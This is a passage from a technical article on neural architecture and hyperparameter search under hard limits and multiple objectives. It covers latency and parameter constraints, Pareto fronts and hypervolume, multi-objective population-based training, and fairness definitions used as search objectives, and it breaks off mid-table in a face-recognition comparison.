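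On Connect-4, a dataset of board-game positions, the penalty did at least as well as rejection. Its best network had an error of 27.0%, while the three runs with rejection gave 28.0% to 28.3%. However, all the networks found with the penalty had 3,703 parameters, two over the limit of 3,701. None of them could be used if the limit were strict, though the excess would hardly matter if it were approximate.

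The clearest comparison comes from a benchmark of image classifiers whose accuracies are already on record, which removes the noise of estimating them. The limit was 75 million arithmetic operations per image, and Yang and colleagues ran each search 500 times. These are the averages at one of the four learning rates they tried:

| Method | Operations (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 74.6 ± 0.3 | 42.5% |
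| Penalty, weight −10 | 75.2 ± 1.7 | 47.3% |
| Penalty, weight −1 | 76.0 ± 2.1 | 44.5% |
| Penalty, weight −0.1 | 81.1 ± 5.8 | 41.8% |

The weak penalty gives slightly better classifiers by going 8% over the limit. The strong penalty comes close to the limit, but its networks are almost five points less accurate than those found with rejection. It still doesn't enforce the limit, because it pulls networks toward 75 million from both above and below, and more than half of them ended up above.

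### Limits in evolutionary and Bayesian searches

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and has no layer-by-layer probabilities to distort, so it can apply a limit by ranking the candidates. A feasibility-first rule ranks feasible models above infeasible ones, orders feasible models by accuracy, and orders infeasible models by how close they are to the limit. With a limit of 80 ms, the four phone models from earlier rank B, A, D, C. D ranks above C despite being less accurate, because it is 10 ms over the limit and C is 20 ms over. The rule doesn't require choosing how much accuracy to trade for lower latency. It also guides the search toward the limit when no model meets it yet, which simply rejecting infeasible models does not.

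Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how much each untried candidate would improve on the best one. If the program can check a limit beforehand, as with parameter counts, it leaves out the candidates that fail. It can check other limits, such as those on power use or on the error rate for a particular group, only after trying a candidate. A common rule for these is to multiply the expected improvement by the estimated chance that the candidate will meet the limit. A candidate with an expected gain of 1 point and a 30% chance of meeting the limit scores 0.3, so it ranks below one with an expected gain of 0.5 points and a 90% chance, which scores 0.45.

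Restricting a search to feasible networks does not ensure it finds a good one. Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of search inside the feasible set for five-layer networks on Criteo. Over two thirds of those runs ended with worse networks than the rejection method found. The runs tended to get stuck near the best of their starting networks, and the evolutionary runs left 10% to 21% of the permitted parameters unused.

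### Keeping a blend of networks within the limit

Many searches since 2019 have used gradient descent to choose the architecture as well as to train the weights. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (Heuillet, Nasser and colleagues, 2023) surveys these methods. Gradient descent can't choose directly between a small filter and a large one because there is nothing in between. The search therefore runs a blend, say 60% of one option and 40% of the other, and adjusts the percentages. At the end, it keeps only the strongest option for each choice.

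Search methods that blend options can miss a latency limit for two reasons. Most of them add latency to the loss as a penalty, which doesn't guarantee that the blend stays within the limit. Rounding the blend to a single option at the end also changes the latency. If a block is a blend of 60% of an option that takes 2 ms and 40% of one that takes 1 ms, its expected latency is 1.6 ms, but the finished network will contain the 2 ms option.

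Nayman, Aflalo and colleagues (2021), in *HardCoRe-NAS*, dealt with both. They illustrated the trouble with penalties using a small problem that has nothing to do with networks: find ten numbers that add up to 1 and have the smallest possible sum of squares. The answer is 0.1 for each. A penalty version minimizes

$$\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda \Big(\sum_i x_i - 1\Big)^2$$

and its exact solution has a total of 10λ/(1 + 10λ). That is 0.91 for λ = 1 and 0.99 for λ = 10, and no finite λ brings it to 1. In their tests, gradient descent on this formula often violated the constraint or stopped at a poor solution, depending on λ.

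Their own method starts with a blend whose expected latency is within the limit and stays within it throughout the search. At each step, it uses the current gradient to find the permitted blend that looks best, then moves part of the way there. Moving partway between two permitted blends keeps the expected latency within the limit. With a 40 ms limit, for example, moving a quarter of the way from a 38 ms blend to a 40 ms blend gives 38.5 ms.

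That argument requires latency to change linearly between blends, which is not quite true here. The search chooses both the type of each block and the number of blocks, and the formula for expected latency multiplies the percentages for one by the percentages for the other. Nayman and colleagues therefore change only one set of percentages at a time, because latency is linear in each set when the other is held fixed.

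For the final rounding, they look for the single network that keeps as much as possible of the weight in the blend while staying within the limit. The resulting latencies, in milliseconds, show how much this matters:

| Limit | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rounding | 36 | 42 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 66 |
| Rounding within the limit | 35 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 54 | 60 |

The usual rounding broke the limit every time, by as much as 6 ms.

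Nayman and colleagues say their networks strictly satisfy the latency limit, which is true of the expected latency that the search calculates. On actual processors, four of the eight networks in their main comparison exceeded their limits. Those with limits of 25, 30 and 40 ms on a GPU took 27, 32 and 41 ms, and one with a limit of 60 ms on a CPU took 61 ms. These overruns come from errors in estimating latency, so no search procedure can remove them by enforcing the limit on the estimate more strictly.

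The method searches about 10<sup>27</sup> architectures. It trains the large shared network only once, which takes 400 hours on a graphics processor. Each finished network then takes another 15 hours, so it is practical for a company with several devices and deadlines to set a separate limit for each.

### Learning the weight of the penalty

Another approach keeps the penalty but lets the search set its weight. LightNAS, which Huai, Kong and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence*, came out of a practical annoyance. With a fixed penalty weight, its developers needed around ten searches to get a network with the latency they wanted. LightNAS minimizes

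$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} + \lambda \left(\frac{\text{LAT}}{T} - 1\right)$$

and updates λ after each step by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \left(\frac{\text{LAT}}{T} - 1\right)$$

where *T* is the target latency and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose the target is 20 ms and η is 0.0005. If the current network takes 24 ms, then LAT/*T* − 1 is 0.2, and λ rises by 0.0001. It goes on rising while the network is too slow, so the pressure for speed builds up until the network changes. If the latency drops to 18 ms, λ starts to fall by 0.00005 per step, and accuracy counts for more again. λ can only come to rest when the latency equals the target.

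In effect, the search finds the exchange rate that brings it to the chosen latency. Bender and colleagues had looked for this number by running seven searches with different exponents.

Like the absolute-value reward, the rule treats *T* as a target rather than an upper limit and assumes that larger networks are more accurate. The formula allows λ to become negative, in which case the search rewards slower networks.

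Huai and colleagues write that LightNAS finds a network that "strictly satisfies the specified latency constraint" in a single search. They base this on plots of searches for the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines, in which latency converges to the target. The plotted latency is predicted by a small neural network they trained, which has a typical error of 0.41 ms. The predicted latency reaches the target, but the real latency could be a few tenths of a millisecond above or below it. That is close enough for most purposes but does not guarantee that the network stays within the limit.

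In a recent successor, *Exploring Deep-to-Shallow Transformable Neural Networks for Intelligent Embedded Systems*, Luo and Liu (2025) use the same update rule but make a more careful claim about meeting latency targets. They search for deep networks in which some groups of layers can be merged into one after training, making the deployed network shallower and faster. They trained their latency predictor on 1,000 merged networks timed on each device. Its typical error was 0.04 ms on the Xavier and 0.78 ms on the Jetson Nano, a weaker machine. For targets from 20 to 25 ms on the Xavier, they ran each search three times from different random starts and report that the searches consistently ended "around" the target. Their published latencies are measurements on the devices. In a comparison of three versions of the search, all three networks took 20.0 ms.

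### What a limit leaves out

Once a model meets a hard limit, the search ignores how far it beats that limit. With a limit of 80 ms, the search would pick the slower model B over the 70 ms model A even if B were only a hundredth of a point more accurate. If a faster model would also save battery, the engineer needs to add speed or energy as an objective alongside the limit.

A limit can also be so tight that no model meets it. None of the four phone models runs in 60 ms, so a search that only rejects models over that limit would have nothing to learn from. A search can also fail when feasible networks exist but are rare. TabNAS samples networks to estimate *P*(feasible) and divides by that estimate when it updates its controller. If none of the sampled networks is feasible, the estimate is zero, and the update becomes so large that the controller gets stuck. On Criteo, with 8,000 candidates,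 the search failed with 256 samples and needed at least 2,048. For nine-layer networks on Volkert, Yang and colleagues used five million. A penalty works better when feasible networks are rare, because it is smaller for a network that is slightly too large than for one that is far too large.

Even when some models fit, they may not be good enough to use. Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *An affordable hardware-aware neural architecture search for deploying convolutional neural networks*, searched for image classifiers for microcontrollers that use very little power. They set hard limits on working memory, storage and the number of operations, and added a limit on the memory of the computer running the search. On the task of telling whether an image shows a person, the results were:

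| Working memory of the chip | Memory used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 KiB | 20 KiB | 71.7% |
| 32 KiB | 24 KiB | 74.1% |
| 40 KiB | 28.5 KiB | 77.0% |

MCUNet, a search for larger microcontrollers, had produced a network with 87.4% accuracy on the same task, but that network needs 168.5 KiB of memory and can't run on any of the three chips. Memory may not account for the whole ten-point difference in accuracy. MCUNet's search took more than 300 hours on graphics processors, while Garavagno and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop in a little over three hours and varied only the width of the first layer and the number of blocks. All three searches stayed within their limits, but someone who needs 85% accuracy would have to buy a bigger chip.

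Finding out how much accuracy a looser limit would allow takes another search. Nayman and colleagues ran their search at five latency limits on the same ordinary processor, and accuracy rose from 75.8% at 40 ms to 76.4% at 45 ms, 77.1% at 50 ms, 77.6% at 55 ms and 78.0% at 60 ms. An engineer who had set the limit at 40 ms without much thought might well have accepted 50 ms if they had known it would add 1.3 percentage points.

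## Pareto fronts and multi-objective population-based training

Nayman and colleagues had to run a separate search for each latency limit to learn how much accuracy it allowed. Other researchers try to find the whole Pareto front in one run, so that an engineer can see how accuracy changes with latency before choosing a model. The engineer doesn't have to weight the criteria or set a limit in advance, but still has to trade one criterion against another when picking a model from the front.

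### Compromises that no weights select

Tracing the front by repeating a search with different weights in a weighted sum can miss good compromises, however many weights one tries. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) on two objectives, where higher is better. None dominates another. If the first objective has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are *w*, 0.45 and 1 − *w*. The larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme models always has a higher weighted sum than the middle one.

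The middle model loses because it lies below the straight line joining the other two. At (0.55, 0.55) it would lie above the line and win for any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55.

Model B from the phone example narrowly avoids this problem. Its accuracy is 75.0%, while the straight line from A to C gives 74.87% at the same latency of 80 ms. A fixed penalty per millisecond therefore selects B only if the penalty is between 0.08 and 0.10 points of accuracy. If B's accuracy were 74.8%, no fixed penalty would select it, although it would still be more accurate than A and faster than C. The reward in *MnasNet* can miss models in the same way, because its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of accuracy and latency.

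Karl and colleagues state the general result. Positive weights always lead to a model on the Pareto front, but no weights lead to one on a non-convex part of it, where the front sags below the line between its neighbors. They also describe two methods that can reach such models:

- **A hard limit.** If we require at least 0.4 on the second objective and maximize the first, the middle model wins.
- **The largest shortfall.** The Tchebycheff method compares each model with an ideal point, here (1, 1), and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. The middle model falls short by 0.55 on both objectives, while each extreme model falls short by 1 on one of them. The middle model wins for any *w* between about 0.36 and 0.64.

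Both methods still return one model per run and need someone to choose the limit or the weights.

### Ranking models by dominance

A search that keeps a population can rank it without any weights. Non-dominated sorting works like this:

1. Find all the models that no other model dominates. These form the first front.
2. Set them aside and find the models that nothing dominates among the rest. These form the second front.
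3. Repeat until every model belongs to a front, and rank earlier fronts above later ones.

Among the phone models, A, B and C form the first front and D forms the second.

Ranking models by Pareto dominance leaves many ties, which most searches break by favoring models that are far from others. Among tied models, NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from the early 2000s, puts the best on each objective first and orders the rest by crowding distance, the sum of the gaps between a model's two neighbors on each objective. *FAQNAS* (2025) searches networks that combine ordinary and quantum computing, and uses NSGA-II to minimize error, operation counts and the number of parameters.

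Dushatskiy and colleagues use a different rule for spacing. They rank the model with the highest value on the first objective at the top, then repeatedly add the model farthest from its nearest already-ranked neighbor. With accuracy as the first objective, the phone models rank C, A, B, D, whereas the feasibility-first rule with an 80 ms limit ranked them B, A, D, C.

Spacing rules keep the population from crowding into one part of the front, whether or not anyone wants the models at its ends. Distances also depend on units. A gap of 20 ms would outweigh one of 1.6 percentage points unless the two objectives were rescaled, and the choice of scale affects which models count as isolated.

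Dominance also becomes less informative as the number of objectives grows, because a model that beats another on even one objective can't be dominated by it. Karl and colleagues say that NSGA-II works very well with two objectives but breaks down with more.

### Hypervolume and the reference point

Researchers usually compare two searches that each return a set of models by calculating hypervolume, the size of the region that each set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. For the phone models, suppose the reference point is 110 ms and 73% accuracy. Between 70 and 80 ms, the best available model is A, which is 1 point above the reference accuracy, so this strip has an area of 10. Between 80 and 100 ms, B is 2 points above it, which adds 40. Between 100 and 110 ms, C is 3.6 points above it, which adds 36. D adds nothing, so the total is 86.

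The reference point can decide which search looks better. Suppose one search returned A and B, and another returned only C:

| Reference point | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 110 ms, 73% | **70** | 36 |
| 200 ms, 73% | 250 | **360** |

Moving the reference point to 200 ms gives C credit for beating many slow models that nobody might want. If one set dominates the other, meaning that for each model in the other set it contains one that matches or beats it, and the reverse is not true, then it has the larger hypervolume from any reference point that is worse than all the models. The reference point matters when each set has a model that the other doesn't match or beat, which is common.

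Karl and colleagues report that the usual reference point for hypervolume is the worst value of each objective on the front, or a point slightly beyond it. Dushatskiy and colleagues pooled the fronts from all the methods they tested and set the reference point 10% of the range beyond the worst values. Eriksson, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing model accuracy and latency using Bayesian multi-objective neural architecture search*, used the accuracy and latency of the model that Facebook already had in production. A model slower than that one therefore adds no hypervolume, however accurate it is.

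Hypervolume is still a standard measure. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) uses it to compare methods on 14 architecture-search tasks. Bayesian searches also use it to choose the next candidate, by estimating how much each untried one would increase the hypervolume.

### Population-based training with several objectives

Dushatskiy and colleagues adapted population-based training to several objectives by changing how it ranks the networks. Their method, MO-PBT, works as follows:

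1. Start 32 networks with the same architecture, each with its own weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each network for two epochs and measure every objective on validation data.
3. Rank the networks by non-dominated sorting, and by spacing within each front.
4. Replace each of the bottom eight with a copy of a network drawn at random from the top eight.
5. Perturb the copied hyperparameters. Each usually moves up to three places along a list of allowed values, and occasionally takes a fresh value from anywhere on the list.

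Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the networks have trained for 100 epochs, so there are about 50 rounds of ranking.

All the networks share one architecture and take about the same time to run, so the method is of little use for optimizing latency. It suits objectives that depend on the weights, such as fairness or resistance to attack.

Dushatskiy and colleagues tested three kinds of trade-off, and in all of them the search could also tune a weight in the training loss:

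- **Precision and recall.** Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. The data were three tables: Adult (incomes), Higgs (particle physics) and Click (ad clicks). The search tuned how much each class counted in the loss.
- **Accuracy and fairness.** The data were Adult and CelebA, the celebrity photographs. The search tuned the λ in front of the gap between men and women. One version had a single fairness objective, and another had two, based on different definitions of fairness.
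- **Accuracy and robustness.** Robustness here means accuracy on images that an attack has slightly altered. The data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. The search tuned the weight of a loss term for altered images.

Dushatskiy and colleagues compared MO-PBT with random search, two versions of MO-ASHA, and several versions of ordinary population-based training. MO-ASHA starts many configurations and stops the weaker ones early. Some of the population-based training versions selected on a single objective. Others combined the objectives into one score, either by drawing new random weights at each ranking or by giving each network its best score over 100 random sets of weights. The researchers ran each method ten times on the tabular data and five times on the image data.

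### What selection on a front achieved

MO-PBT had the highest average hypervolume on all nine combinations of task and dataset. The table compares it with random search on validation data (hypervolumes multiplied by 100, comparable only within a row):

| Objectives | Data | Random search | MO-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall | Adult | 68.69 | 70.59 |
| | Higgs | 36.88 | 39.22 |
| | Click | 35.22 | 37.39 |
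| Accuracy, one fairness measure | CelebA | 16.51 | 16.76 |
| | Adult | 3.64 | 3.81 |
| Accuracy, two fairness measures | CelebA | 11.09 | 11.43 |
| | Adult | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy, robustness | CIFAR-10 | 33.84 | 35.40 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 17.90 | 18.65 |

Every difference is more than twice the standard deviation between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The differences are modest, though, partly because random search is a stronger baseline here than its name suggests. It draws the loss weight at random, so some networks train mainly for accuracy and others mainly for the added criterion, which already spreads them along the trade-off. All the methods could tune this weight, so they were compared on equal terms, but the comparison can't show how fair or robust the networks would have become through selection alone.

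Selecting on a single objective could be much worse. When the population was selected on accuracy alone, robustness was poor, and the hypervolume on test data was 30% lower than with MO-PBT on CIFAR-10 (24.54 compared with 34.99) and 37% lower on CIFAR-100 (11.98 compared with 19.03). On validation data, random search was only about 4% behind MO-PBT on both datasets. A loss weight for robustness could be tuned, but this evidently did not protect robustness when selection was based only on accuracy.

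Selecting on fairness alone produced mostly inaccurate models. With one fairness measure, it gave hypervolumes of 15.17 on CelebA and 2.80 on Adult, both lower than those of random search. Selecting on accuracy alone harmed fairness less than it harmed robustness. With two fairness measures, it gave test hypervolumes of 10.99 on CelebA and 1.68 on Adult, compared with 11.36 and 1.80 for MO-PBT.

Combining the objectives into one score generally worked better than using only one of them, but worse than MO-PBT. A likely reason is that each round used one set of weights to rank the whole population. If the weights in one round favor accuracy, the most robust networks may be overwritten before a later round favors them. Plots of the networks fit this explanation, since those from the combined scores cluster in one area while those from MO-PBT are spread along the trade-off. The blind spot of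 weighted sums is probably not the reason, because the score with random weights was mostly based on a model's worst weighted objective, and this kind of score can select the middle model in the three-point example.

MO-PBT did not always give the widest spread of models, however. Dushatskiy and colleagues also divided the objective space into 361 sectors radiating from the reference point and counted how many contained a model on the front. On CIFAR-10, MO-PBT covered 9.6% of the sectors and standard MO-ASHA 3.0%. On CelebA with one fairness measure, MO-PBT covered 7.2%, standard MO-ASHA 7.4% and random search 8.1%, but these differences were within the variation between runs. MO-PBT's advantage on that task came from finding better models.

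Some models on a front may also be useless. Ranking by dominance helps explain why many networks gave every CelebA photograph the same label. Such a network has a perfect fairness score, so only an equally fair and more accurate network can dominate it, and the spacing rule tends to favor networks at the ends of the front. In a separate test, Dushatskiy and colleagues ranked any network no more accurate than a same-label classifier below all the others. This reduced the number of useless networks but barely improved the hypervolume, so they left this change out of their main experiments.

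In Appendix C of their paper, Dushatskiy and colleagues check whether the results carry over to test data. They re-evaluated the models from each validation front on the test data, dropped any that another now dominated, and recalculated the hypervolume. MO-PBT still came first on every task, but its lead shrank on some. On Adult with one fairness measure, its hypervolume was 3.79, compared with 3.75 for standard MO-ASHA, each with a standard deviation of 0.02.

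In further experiments, MO-PBT had a larger hypervolume than a Bayesian search given the same running time, and a larger one than NSGA-II when each method could train 32 networks in full. Populations of 64 did better than populations of 32, especially with three objectives, where the front is a surface and takes more models to cover.

Most recent work on population-based training is not multi-objective. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) cites MO-PBT but is about restarting the search. Xu and colleagues (2026) used population-based training on language models and selected on a single fitness score. Multi-objective tuning has continued with other search methods. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses Bayesian optimization to tune networks that can be proven to resist small changes in the input.

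### Fronts in architecture search

When the architecture can vary, a search can also treat latency and network size as objectives. Covering the resulting Pareto front takes a lot of compute because it requires training both small and large networks.

*Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) reduces the computation needed in two ways. Its method, LEMONADE, creates new networks by altering existing ones, for example by adding or removing a layer, and carries over the trained weights so that each new network starts out almost as accurate as its parent. Because counting parameters takes much less computation than training, LEMONADE also generates many candidates, measures their size, and trains only a sample, favoring sizes that are rare in the population. If networks with a million parameters are ten times as common as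 those with 100,000, a candidate with 100,000 parameters is ten times as likely to be trained as one with a million.

LEMONADE used five objectives: performance on CIFAR-10, performance on CIFAR-100, number of parameters, number of operations, and running time. After five days on 16 graphics processors, it returned a front of about 300 networks. In another experiment, it searched for a building block to repeat throughout a network. The resulting networks with about a million parameters had an error of 3.69% on CIFAR-10, against 4.78% for DPP-Net, a multi-objective search that other researchers developed in parallel. LEMONADE's larger networks had slightly higher errors than those from searches that optimized only accuracy, with 3.05% against 2.89% at about 4.7 million parameters and 2.58% against 2.30% at 13 to 14 million. The methods also differed in their starting points and computing budgets,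 so the gap is not due only to covering a whole front.

LEMONADE's results are dated, but the compute needed to cover several devices is still a concern. In *Multi-Objective Differentiable Neural Architecture Search*, Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to propose architectures given a description of the device and a preference vector, such as 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for latency. During training, the method draws preferences at random, scores each proposed architecture by the weighted sum of the objectives, and updates the network by gradient descent. Afterwards, anyone can enter a new preference and get an architecture without another search.

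They tested this on 19 devices, six of which were not used in the search. The search took 22 hours on one GPU, plus three hours to train a latency predictor. They then requested 24 architectures per device, using evenly spaced preferences. On every device, the resulting fronts had a larger average hypervolume over three runs than those of all competing methods.

The method relies on weighted sums, so non-convex fronts could be a problem. Sukthanker and colleagues tested it on language models in the style of GPT-2, where the front between prediction quality and energy use is known to be non-convex. The method matched or beat the others with the same time budget. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method found the models in the non-convex parts of the front, since the other methods may have missed them too. Sukthanker and colleagues also warn that gradients may favor one objective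 and leave parts of the front unexplored, and that predicted latencies may differ from real ones.

### Picking a model from the front

Searching for a Pareto front avoids trading criteria away during the search. MO-PBT, for example, kept robust networks that selection on accuracy alone would have discarded. But the person who makes the final choice can still discard them. Someone who always picks the most accurate phone model gets C, the same model that a search on accuracy alone would have returned.

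In *NSGA-Net*, Lu, Whalen and colleagues (2018) searched for image classifiers with low error and few operations, ranking 1,200 networks with NSGA-II. From the final front, they picked the network with the lowest error, widened its layers and trained it again. It reached an error of 3.85% on CIFAR-10 and needed 1,290 million operations per image. In a second experiment, they built two networks from the same components, which the search had found. The smaller had an error of 2.75% with 535 million operations. The larger had an error of 2.50% but needed 4,147 million operations, almost eight times as many.

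Lu and colleagues picked the most accurate network from their front to compare with networks from other searches, because the whole fronts from other multi-objective searches had not been published. They included other networks from their own front in an appendix for readers who cared more about speed. Still, they gave no weight to the number of operations when choosing the network for their headline result.

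Other papers leave the choice open. Elsken and colleagues say the user can select a suitable model afterwards, which is difficult with 300 networks and five objectives. Dushatskiy and colleagues evaluate whole fronts and do not pick a model. Sukthanker and colleagues let the user state a preference, which again requires an exchange rate between objectives. However, the user can see the results of 24 preferences before choosing one, whereas an engineer using the *MnasNet* reward had to choose an exponent before seeing any results.

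Eriksson and colleagues needed to choose a model to deploy in a program that interprets spoken or typed requests on a phone or smart speaker. They describe the choice only as balancing quality and latency. They measured hypervolume from the production model, so only models that improved on both objectives added to it. In 240 trials, near-random sampling found two such models. Their Bayesian search cut latency by more than 25% while also improving accuracy, so the team could choose a faster model without losing accuracy.

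## Fairness as a search objective

Fairness has many definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. Two engineers may therefore disagree about how fair a network is, even though they would measure roughly the same latency for it on the same phone. Before a search can optimize fairness, someone has to pick a formula, and that choice affects which model the search selects.

### Two definitions that conflict

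Most formulas compare how a model treats two or more groups of people. Suppose a model decides on loans. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that it approves an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant would in fact repay, and S the group that the applicant belongs to. Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$$

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome:

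$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, S=1) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Equalized odds requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds among people who would not repay. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for those who would repay. Exact equality is rare, so searches usually minimize the gap between groups or set a limit on it.

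As an invented example, take two groups of 100 applicants. In group 1, 50 would repay, and in group 2, 20 would.

| Model | Approved (group 1, group 2) | Repayers approved | Non-repayers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 45, 24 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 86.5% |
| F | 35, 35 | 66%, 95% | 4%, 20% | 82.0% |
| Reject everyone | 0, 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 65.0% |

Model E satisfies equalized odds but has a 21-point gap in approval rates between groups. Model F satisfies statistical parity, but among applicants who would repay, those in group 1 are much less likely to get a loan than those in group 2.

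No useful model could satisfy both definitions exactly here. If a share *p* of a group would repay, and the model approves a share *t* of the repayers and *f* of the others, its approval rate for the group is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Equalized odds makes *t* and *f* the same in both groups, so the approval rates differ by

$$(p_1 - p_2)(t - f)$$

which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for model E. When the groups repay at different rates, this is zero only if *t* = *f*, meaning that the model approves people who would repay no more often than people who would not. A small tolerance leaves room for models that do better than that, but the two definitions still pull against each other.

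### The same answer for everyone

A model that rejects everyone or approves everyone satisfies both definitions perfectly, so a search that scores models on fairness alone cannot rank a better model above it. Dushatskiy and colleagues encountered this problem when many of their networks gave every celebrity photograph the same label.

A search for both fairness and accuracy can still fail to find a useful model. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) tuned random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required statistical parity to within 5 percentage points, meaning that the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much could differ by no more than that. In an example run, random search found models within the limit, but the best was only about 76.3% accurate, the same as always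 predicting the more common answer.

Their analysis of the hyperparameters suggests why this happens. They trained 1,000 random configurations for each combination of algorithm and dataset, and found that the settings with the most influence on fairness tended to control regularization, which keeps a model simple so that it does not fit the training data too closely. In a linear model, for instance, regularization shrinks the weights, including those on gender and anything correlated with it. A moderate amount can make the model fairer, but without an upper bound it shrinks all the weights to zero, and the model gives everyone the same answer.

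### What fairness cost in hyperparameter searches

Perrone and colleagues treated fairness as a hard limit. Their Bayesian search uses the rule described earlier, multiplying a candidate's expected gain in accuracy by its estimated chance of meeting the limit. Until it finds a fair model, it ranks candidates only by that chance. On the census data, this search reached its best fair model about five times faster than random search. An ordinary Bayesian search could get stuck among accurate but unfair models and return nothing within the limit.

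Improving fairness could require only a small loss of accuracy. Among random forests that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, accepting a drop in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 could reduce the fairness gap from 0.13 to 0.04.

The search changed only the hyperparameters of ordinary models, so Perrone and colleagues also compared it with methods that build fairness into the training of the weights. With linear models and a limit of 10 points on the gap, the best of these methods, FERM, had errors about one to two points lower than the search on all three datasets: 16.4% against 17.5% for the search on the census data, 18.5% against 19.6% on credit risk, and 28.5% against 30.7% on reoffending. Two other such methods did worse than the search. Perrone and colleagues report results only on validation data.

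Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, used a weighted sum instead:

$$\alpha \times \text{performance} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{fairness}$$

Their main test used more than 500,000 real applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. They measured performance as the share of frauds caught while wrongly refusing fewer than 5% of honest applicants. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest rate of wrongful refusals in any age group by the highest, so 100% would mean equal rates.

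They added this score to three existing search methods. One was Hyperband, which tries many configurations on a small part of the data, drops the worst, and gives the rest more data. They ran it with α fixed at 0.5 and with an automatic rule that shifts weight toward whichever objective has the lower average so far. For example, if the models tried so far average 0.6 on performance and 0.3 on fairness, α falls to 0.35. These are the test results, averaged over 15 runs:

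| Search | Frauds caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, performance only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Hyperband, automatic α | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Hyperband, α = 0.5 | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Bayesian search, performance only | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| Bayesian search, α = 0.5 | 59.2% | 80.0% |

With the automatic rule, the bank would miss about 4 more frauds in every 100, and fairness would more than double. Cruz and colleagues estimate that this would let 411 more honest older applicants open an account each month. With the fixed weight, Hyperband lost almost 16 points of performance, and its gain in fairness over the automatic rule was not statistically significant.

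The searches that optimized performance alone arrived at unfair models even though fairer ones performed equally well. Cruz and colleagues found a wide range of fairness at every level of performance, and a search that does not measure fairness cannot select for it.

### Choosing an architecture for face recognition

Architecture can also affect fairness. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) studied face identification, in which a system searches a collection of pictures for the person in a given photograph. They counted an error whenever the closest match was someone else. They measured fairness by rank disparity, the difference between the average ranks for men and women, where a photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that the system places closer to it than the correct match.

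They first trained 29 existing architectures in various configurations, 355 runs in all, on gender-balanced subsets of two face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. Among the reasonably accurate networks, error and disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2). A search might therefore find networks that were both accurate and fair.

Dooley and colleagues started the search from Dual Path Networks (DPN), the architecture with the lowest error on both datasets. DPN repeats a block of three operations. Each operation could be any of nine options, which combine three filter sizes with normalization before the filter, after it or not at all, for a total of 9³ = 729 architectures. The search also covered three training losses, three optimizers (rules for updating the weights) and the learning rate. Dooley and colleagues used a Bayesian method called SMAC to search for low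 error and low rank disparity together, training weak candidates for as few as 25 epochs and strong ones for 100. None of the training losses contained a fairness term, so any improvement in fairness had to come from the choice of architecture and hyperparameters.

The search produced one network for VGGFace2 and three for CelebA. Dooley and colleagues compared them with hand-designed networks, and also applied three established methods for reducing bias. "Flipped" randomly changes training labels in the group that the system serves better, "Angular" makes training separate the faces of the two groups by different margins, and "SensitiveNets" tries to remove information about gender from a trained network. Each cell gives the error in percent, then the rank disparity, first for VGGFace2 and then for CelebA:

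| VGGFace2 | Searched (301) | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.66 / 0.23 | 3.56 / 0.27 | 4.09 / 0.27 | 5.47 / 0.38 |
| Flipped | 4.95 / 0.18 | 5.87 / 0.32 | 5.73 / 0.45 | 5.75 / 0.44 |
| Angular | 4.14 / 0.25 | 6.06 / 0.36 | 5.47 / 0.26 | 5.23 / 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20 / 0.41 | 4.76 / 0.34 | 4.75 / 0.25 | 5.03 / 0.30 |

| CelebA | Searched (000) | Searched (010) | Searched (680) | ArcFace |
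|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.25 / 2.18 | 4.14 / 2.27 | 3.22 / 1.96 | 11.30 / 4.60 |
| Flipped | 5.20 / 0.03 | 12.27 / 5.46 | 12.42 / 4.50 | 13.56 / 2.70 |
| Angular | 3.45 / 2.28 | 4.50 / 2.50 | 3.80 / 4.16 | 9.90 / 5.60 |
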